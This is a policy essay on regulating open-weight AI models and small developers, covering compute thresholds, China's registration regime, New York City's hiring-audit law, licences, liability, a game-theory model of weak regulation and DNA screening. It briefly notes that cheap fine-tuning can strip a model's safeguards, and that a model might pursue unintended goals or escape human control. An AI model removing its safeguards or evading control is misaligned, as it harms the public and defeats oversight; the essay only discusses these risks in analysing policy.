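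No small actor comes close to these thresholds. Covenant-72B, the model that strangers trained together over the internet, used about 1/200 of the computation needed to reach California's threshold. A person who fine-tunes a much larger model also stays outside the California law, because the law counts only the computation that developers themselves have used or intend to use.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, could have covered more developers. Open-source developers objected that it would make people responsible for what strangers did with their models, and its sponsor amended it several times in 2024. Under the final version, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken over legal responsibility for it only after spending at least $10 million on the fine-tuning. The governor vetoed the bill.

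Open-source developers also won changes to a law that has little to do with AI. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask users for their age when they set up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes how developers and users explained this to lawmakers, who then revised the rules to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

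Slater concludes that a developer's duties should match what that developer knows and controls. This is reasonable for age checks, because Apple and Microsoft can still carry them out for most users. But an exemption based on the licence would work badly for AI safety. Someone who redistributes models that lack safeguards could qualify by choosing the right licence from a menu, even though they know what the models are for.

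### Registration in China

China's rules reach small firms more directly than American or European rules do, because a company may have to register a public generative AI service no matter how little computation it used. A security assessment comes before registration. A national standard for that assessment calls for the service to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and to refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer. Unacceptable content includes anything that violates "core socialist values", so the tests serve censorship as well as safety.

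The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody has published the number of services that should have registered.

Chinese regulators find violators partly through app stores. Shortly before the country's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. Since September 2025, app stores have had to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check how they label it.

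The Cyberspace Administration also runs campaigns, including one that began in April 2025 against unregistered services and other misuse of AI. By June the agency had reported action against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products. It acted for many reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many products had failed to register, but it was ten times the number of registered services, which suggests that much activity was taking place outside the system.

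The registration rules apply to services, so someone who only uploads a modified model seems to fall outside them. Tse and colleagues note that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recommends that model developers and open-source communities work together on clearer lists of prohibited uses and on disclosing risks, but nobody has to follow these recommendations.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

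When few firms appear to follow a rule, the likely causes are that it doesn't apply to them, nobody is checking, or they can't comply. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied example, though it regulates employers rather than AI developers. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races.

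*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audits from only 18 and notices from 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can confirm that a firm complies but can't show that it doesn't.

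The published results look suspiciously good. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the ratios in the audits that the students found were above 0.8. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, but a poor one could help someone sue the employer under federal law, so employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them.

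Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Large companies have lawyers and compliance staff, so small developers are unlikely to do better under a law like this one.

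### What happened when someone checked the checkers

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). There is little doubt that the law applied to these companies, since they had published audits, so the second cause, weak checking, is a much better explanation here.

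The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. Its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Job applicants also seldom know that a tool has rejected them.

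The fines are large enough to encourage compliance. At $1,500 a day, a single violation could cost $547,500 a year. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), it would be worth buying if the chance of paying the full fine exceeded about 4%. But as of September 2024, the city had brought no enforcement actions.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. That may change under a new commissioner, who has more money and staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's current priorities.

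EU lawmakers have dealt with part of the "null compliance" problem. A developer that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, must still register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, but the Parliament and the member states kept it. Inspectors will therefore have a list of the firms that exempted themselves, but not of those that ignored the law altogether.

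### Licences and safety information

Small developers also lose track of the private rules in licences when models are built into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the GitHub projects that used them. In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application's permissive licence left out restrictions in the model's licence. That is more than twice the 15% of parent-child model links where the licence changed, although the two studies counted different things. A developer who builds on such an application would have little reason to suspect that any restriction existed.

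Many models have no restrictions to lose. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, both original and modified:

| What the model's page contains | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
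| Some safety information | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

About 61% of the models have permissive licences, which let people use them for almost anything. A firm that uses one of these models for a dangerous purpose doesn't break the licence, though it may break a law. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19% of the sample. Neither the models' licences nor their model cards mention the policy, so few downstream developers are likely to know about it.

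Even a clear policy may be hard to enforce. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, because the user may never have agreed to them. Copyright may not protect a model's weights, which would weaken any licence that relies on copyright.

The 75.2% figure overstates how much safety information the cards contain, because Chae and colleagues searched for key terms, and many cards contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone tested it. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Modified models probably do worse than the sample as a whole, since their cards are on average about half as long as those of the models they are based on. But a small actor who leaves out safety information usually breaks no law, so the first cause explains most of this gap.

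### Who has paid a penalty?

Regulators have acted against some small AI firms under older laws on advertising and privacy. DoNotPay, an American company that advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer.

The same month, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose product summarises patients' records for hospitals. The state alleged that the company had exaggerated the product's accuracy. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and agreed to tell customers more about the product's limits.

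Advertising made both cases possible. An outsider can't see that a firm has skipped a test, but can see a public claim and ask for the evidence behind it. This approach could work well against the maker of a medical-notes app, which has to persuade clinics that its product is accurate, but it would do little against someone who gives away a modified model and makes no claims about it.

A government can also cancel an order when its priorities change. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, a small company with an AI writing tool, from selling a service that generated customer reviews, because people could use it to write fake ones. A year later the FTC cancelled the order, citing the new administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI.

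Collecting money from a foreign firm is harder still. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties of about €96 million on Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from photographs on the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said the company had ignored the fines, and filed a criminal complaint against it and its managers in Austria. The authorities found the violation easily and read the law as covering it, but Clearview had no assets within their reach, which is the same obstacle that makes a poor firm judgment-proof.

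These are a few well-known cases, and there seems to be no public tally of the fines small AI firms have actually paid. Announced fines are a poor measure of this, as Clearview's case shows.

### Firms that cannot comply

Some firms would follow a rule if they could. The EU planned to give developers of high-risk systems technical standards, and a firm that met them could presume that it met the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Without a standard, a firm has to work out what the law requires, and a firm with five employees usually can't pay lawyers and engineers to do that as a large company can. This is one reason the postponement helps small firms more than large ones.

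A more lasting problem is that small developers may know too little about their base model to find or reduce the risks they create. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information about those models to firms that build on them. But it exempts free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level, as long as the weights and basic information about the architecture and use are public. A small firm that builds on one of these models may therefore receive less documentation than a customer of a closed model, even though both have the same duties.

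New York employers had a similar difficulty, because most of them lease their hiring tools and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data or software. The city put the duty to audit on employers because it has power over businesses within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city had not yet penalized anyone. Employers less worried about the law could keep using the same tools without an audit, at almost no risk.

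## Who should carry the duty to keep modified models safe?

New York City made employers responsible for auditing hiring tools because it could enforce the rule against them, although the software companies knew more about the tools. A government that wants modified AI models to be safe can similarly put the duty on the developers who release base models, or on the people and firms who modify and deploy them. Many technology companies want governments to avoid early restrictions on open-weight models, and some researchers would put more effort into making society harder to attack.

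### Upstream developers

Williams and colleagues expect that rules on upstream developers will be necessary because these developers are few, have money, know their models well and can act before copies spread. They would start with voluntary guidance for everyone. A government that regulates upstream developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models, and should regulate downstream developers only if modified models still cause enough harm to justify it.

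An upstream developer would have to work out which modifications could make its model too dangerous, and add safeguards where it can. Testing only the released version isn't enough. Williams and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues' study of ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use other software. Most of these methods raised test scores as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold would have, and many as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. A developer whose model only just passes a safety test should therefore expect some modified versions to fail it.

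The duties that Williams and colleagues hold in reserve would apply only to people who modify a regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have another reason to think the risk has become unacceptable, such as a warning from the upstream developer. These people would have to register, describe the change, and show that the modified model is still safe enough. The duties would cover someone who strips the safeguards from a regulated model, even if that person stays far below the EU's computing threshold.

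The word "knowingly" gives firms a reason not to test, though, because a medical-notes firm that never tests its model can plead ignorance of damaged safeguards. The law could prevent this by requiring every firm that sells a modified version of a regulated model to run a cheap automated test.

### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

Regulators in other industries already have rules for people who copy or change someone else's product. Williams and colleagues write that a company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States must show that the drug has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. In the EU and Britain, even the original manufacturer needs approval for a major change to a drug, but only has to notify the regulator of a minor one.

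Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by adding fuel-saving wingtips, needs a supplemental certificate. To get one, they have to show how the new part affects the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need a completely new certificate. Similar rules for AI might let small changes through with little or no review and require a new safety test after large ones.

These comparisons work better for commercial products than for free downloads. A drug maker needs a factory and pharmacies, and an airline needs airports, so inspectors have many chances to stop an unapproved product. A modified model needs none of these. The size of a change to a model is also a poor guide to its danger, since a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards.

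A third comparison is with the sale of chemicals that can be used in bombs. EU law requires sellers of some of these chemicals to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. A company can run similar checks on customers who fine-tune a model it hosts, but if it publishes the weights, it doesn't know who has them. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the upstream duties they list would be impractical for open-weight models.

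### Can a developer vouch for a model after release?

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company, which keeps the weights of its own models private, had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

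The main objection is that no developer can guarantee how a model will behave after other people have changed it. If mandatory tests required safeguards that nobody can remove, no highly capable open-weight model would pass today, and the tests would in practice be a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones.

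A well-designed test could make a guarantee unnecessary. Testers could remove the safeguards, improve the model as a skilled modifier would, and measure what it can then do. The developer would only have to show that this modified version lacks a particular dangerous ability. Many small models would pass easily, and a larger one might pass a test for dangerous biology abilities if its developer had filtered the training data well.

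Hacking ability is harder to limit because developers can't yet separate the skills used for attack from those used for defence, so a strict limit would stop some useful models from being published. Testing can measure how capable a model is, but a government still has to decide how much capability is too much. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason not to let AI companies make that decision or run the tests.

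### Modifiers and deployers

The opposite view is that the duty should fall on whoever controls how the model is modified and used. A firm that builds a medical-notes app, for example, chooses the training data, the customers and the checks on the output, while the upstream developer may not know that the app exists. *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 report from the Institute for Law & AI, treats interventions as blunter the further upstream they are. It also discusses giving the duty to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply.

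Who can most easily prevent a harm depends on the harm. An app's maker can most easily find out whether the app invents drug doses, because an upstream developer would have to run similar tests for every profession that might use its model. But the upstream developer can most easily keep knowledge of biological weapons out of the model, by filtering the training data. A small firm has no reliable way to remove that knowledge later.

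One way to make modifiers responsible is liability, which requires whoever causes harm to compensate the victims. Tort law, which covers such claims, already imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. Williams and colleagues see two main advantages. Courts can deal with harms that no regulator foresaw, and firms whose products cause no harm pay no damages. But victims often can't find out how a model works, so they can't prove that a developer was careless or that the carelessness caused the harm.

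The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will let customers sue some online marketplaces, explicitly covers software and makes some claims easier. Victims have to show that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. A firm that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this makes businesses that deploy modified models liable, but that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it won't cover most hobbyists who share models.

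### Firms that can't pay, and insurers that might

Liability also does little to deter firms that can't afford to pay damages, and contracts can't solve this. If the upstream developer's terms require a firm with $150,000 in assets to cover all claims arising from its product, the firm can still pay at most $150,000.

Courts could hold the upstream developer liable only for faults in the base model itself and for failing to warn about known dangers. This would be more reasonable than making it pay whatever the small firm can't. If 10,000 firms used a free model and each caused an average of $20,000 a year in harm that it couldn't pay for, a developer that had to cover the shortfall would owe $200 million a year for products it had never seen, and would probably stop publishing weights.

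Compulsory insurance would give victims someone to claim from. It could also make firms more careful if insurers ran a standard refusal test on each firm's model, for a few dollars, and charged more if the model failed. But insurers would struggle to set the right price because there are few verified cases of harm from modified models.

Shared base models also make the risk harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 app makers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It would expect to pay about $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. Now suppose instead that all the apps use the same base model, which has a 1% chance each year of a hidden flaw leading to a $1 million claim against every app maker. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer could have to pay $1 billion in one year. It would need much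 larger reserves or have to limit its cover for flaws in the base model.

Rules for particular sectors avoid some of these problems because they apply before anyone is hurt. A health regulator could forbid clinics to use any notes app that lacks proof of testing and insurance. The regulator would then need to check clinics, which have fixed addresses and licences to lose, instead of searching for every developer. Such rules would still not reach people who give away modified models or use them at home.

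### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Regulating only small firms can also change what large ones do. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general producer that makes a base model and a specialist that adapts it. The producer first raises the product's safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

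In the simplest numerical version, revenue equals β₁, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Producer: ½β₁ − β₀²

Specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Both stop at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.49. The producer knows that the specialist will have to make up any shortfall, so it does nothing. The specialist does all the work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the law. The table shows how the firms respond to different rules:

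| Rule | Safety added by producer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Producer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Producer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

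If the firms split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule of this kind also lowers safety. They found the same pattern in a version where firms also choose how well the product performs.

A strict rule on the specialist alone makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules on both firms make it just as safe and leave both better off than they would be with no rules. The firms couldn't reach this result through an informal promise, because once the producer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. With legal rules, each firm can rely on the other to do its share.

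Laufer's article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect all their ingredients but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own checks. Laufer stresses that the model is a way to explore a mechanism and doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

The model also assumes that firms always obey. If the producer does nothing because it expects the specialist to comply, and the specialist ignores the rule, safety falls to 0.25, half its level without regulation. A weak rule on small firms could therefore do the most damage where enforcement is poor.

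However, the effect depends on the producer earning money from the specialist's product. A company that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the firms that use them. In the model, such a producer adds no safety, so it has none to withdraw. The model leaves out its real reasons for making an AI model safe, such as its reputation or the needs of its own hosted customers. The warning therefore applies best to hosted models and to licences that bring in fees.

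### The case against restricting openness early

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open-weight models. In response, Nvidia organised an open letter, published on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations signed it, including Hugging Face and Ollama. According to Masnick, OpenAI and Google joined a few days after it was published. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

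The signatories argue that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions adapt advanced models cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that openness can make AI safer, because closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine a public model and find its weaknesses. They add that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

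The letter compares open weights to open-source software, whose users benefit when somebody finds and fixes a flaw. That comparison is weaker for safeguards against misuse. A company that runs a web server wants the corrected version, but a criminal who has downloaded a model without safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

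Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for fraud, where early cases can warn a government before the total harm becomes very large. It is much riskier for biological weapons, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would instead put the burden of proof on the developer. They would allow the release of an advanced model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed, with stricter conditions for more dangerous models. This would not affect most of the small models that people modify today.

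Gomes makes a different case for openness, arguing that restrictions may push people towards foreign suppliers and informal channels that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that many people get round restrictions, but not how many others give up. Countries that can't afford to train their own models would still lose out under restrictions, even if some of their citizens got round them.

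### Are model weights a form of speech?

American limits on publishing weights could also be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have applied it to computer code before. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, but other courts have cited the reasoning.

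Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't find an idea by reading billions of numbers that mainly control what a machine does. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

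Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that a digital photograph is also unreadable until software decodes it. Paradis argues that a language model's weights represent a collection of human writing, which its developers select much as an editor does. Courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, meaning a restriction must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly designed to achieve it. The argument covers only language models, and Paradis thinks governments would have more freedom to regulate harmful uses.

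Whether model weights count as speech was still an open question in October 2026, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). The paper recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Even if weights count as speech, some restrictions could survive. In 2001, an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. A ban on releasing models shown to give substantial help with biological weapons would probably have a better chance of surviving than a ban on releasing all models above a certain size.

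### Preparing for what can't be controlled

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that governments can't keep a dangerous ability out of circulation indefinitely, because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

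Toner recommends that society prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and when it becomes widely available. Society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier and delaying their spread, so she supports some limits on release. Her suggestions include helping the operators of vital services improve their security, using the best models to build defensive tools before attackers get those models, and stockpiling protective equipment against disease.

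The buffer may be short. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a hospital has little time to replace old computer systems. Toner warns that adaptation could fail if progress is very fast or the necessary changes are very hard.

Relying on stronger cyber defence also moves the problem of compliance to many other organisations, including small clinics and local councils. They would have to install updates promptly and protect their accounts, and some lack the money or staff. But unlike someone who removes a model's safeguards, a clinic benefits directly from better security, so like the Bangladeshi brickmakers, it may mainly need training and help.

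### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders is a control that works whichever AI model an attacker has used. Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms, investigate any match and check who the customer is. A person with a modified AI model may have excellent instructions for making a virus but still need the DNA.

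A DNA supplier has two advantages over a model hub as a place to stop misuse. The supplier can see exactly what the customer has ordered, and screening disrupts little legitimate work because most lawful orders don't resemble a dangerous virus. Making long pieces of DNA accurately takes special equipment and skill, whereas a small AI model can run on a home computer.

Screening has gaps, though. An attacker could split an order between several companies or change a sequence so that it no longer matches the list. Even if companies with 90% of the market screen their orders, a determined attacker will look for one that doesn't. A rule therefore needs to cover almost every supplier, including foreign ones and the makers of machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves.

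Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example to build on. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. Governments could instead pass a law that applies directly to the DNA companies, which would be harder for the next administration to reverse.

### Where defence is too slow or too costly

If an attacker gets a dangerous virus, defence becomes much slower. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case. Preparing would be expensive but could still be justified. If a pandemic would cause $10 trillion of damage, defences costing $10 billion a year would pay for themselves if they cut the annual chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. These figures are invented, and the main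 difficulty is that nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

Victims of other harms have almost no defence. A company can update its software, but a teenager can't stop a classmate from putting her photograph into a nudification app unless she avoids ever being photographed. Removing the images afterwards only partly helps. For this harm, resilience can't replace action against the people who make and sell the tools.

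Toner also excludes the danger that an AI system itself escapes human control. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

Delaying a release can be very valuable when a defence is possible but slow. Suppose a vaccine programme needs three years and an open-weight model with the relevant ability will appear in six months. If the programme starts today, society will be exposed for two and a half years. The exposure falls to a year and a half only if nearly all upstream developers withhold such models for another year and the programme keeps to its schedule.
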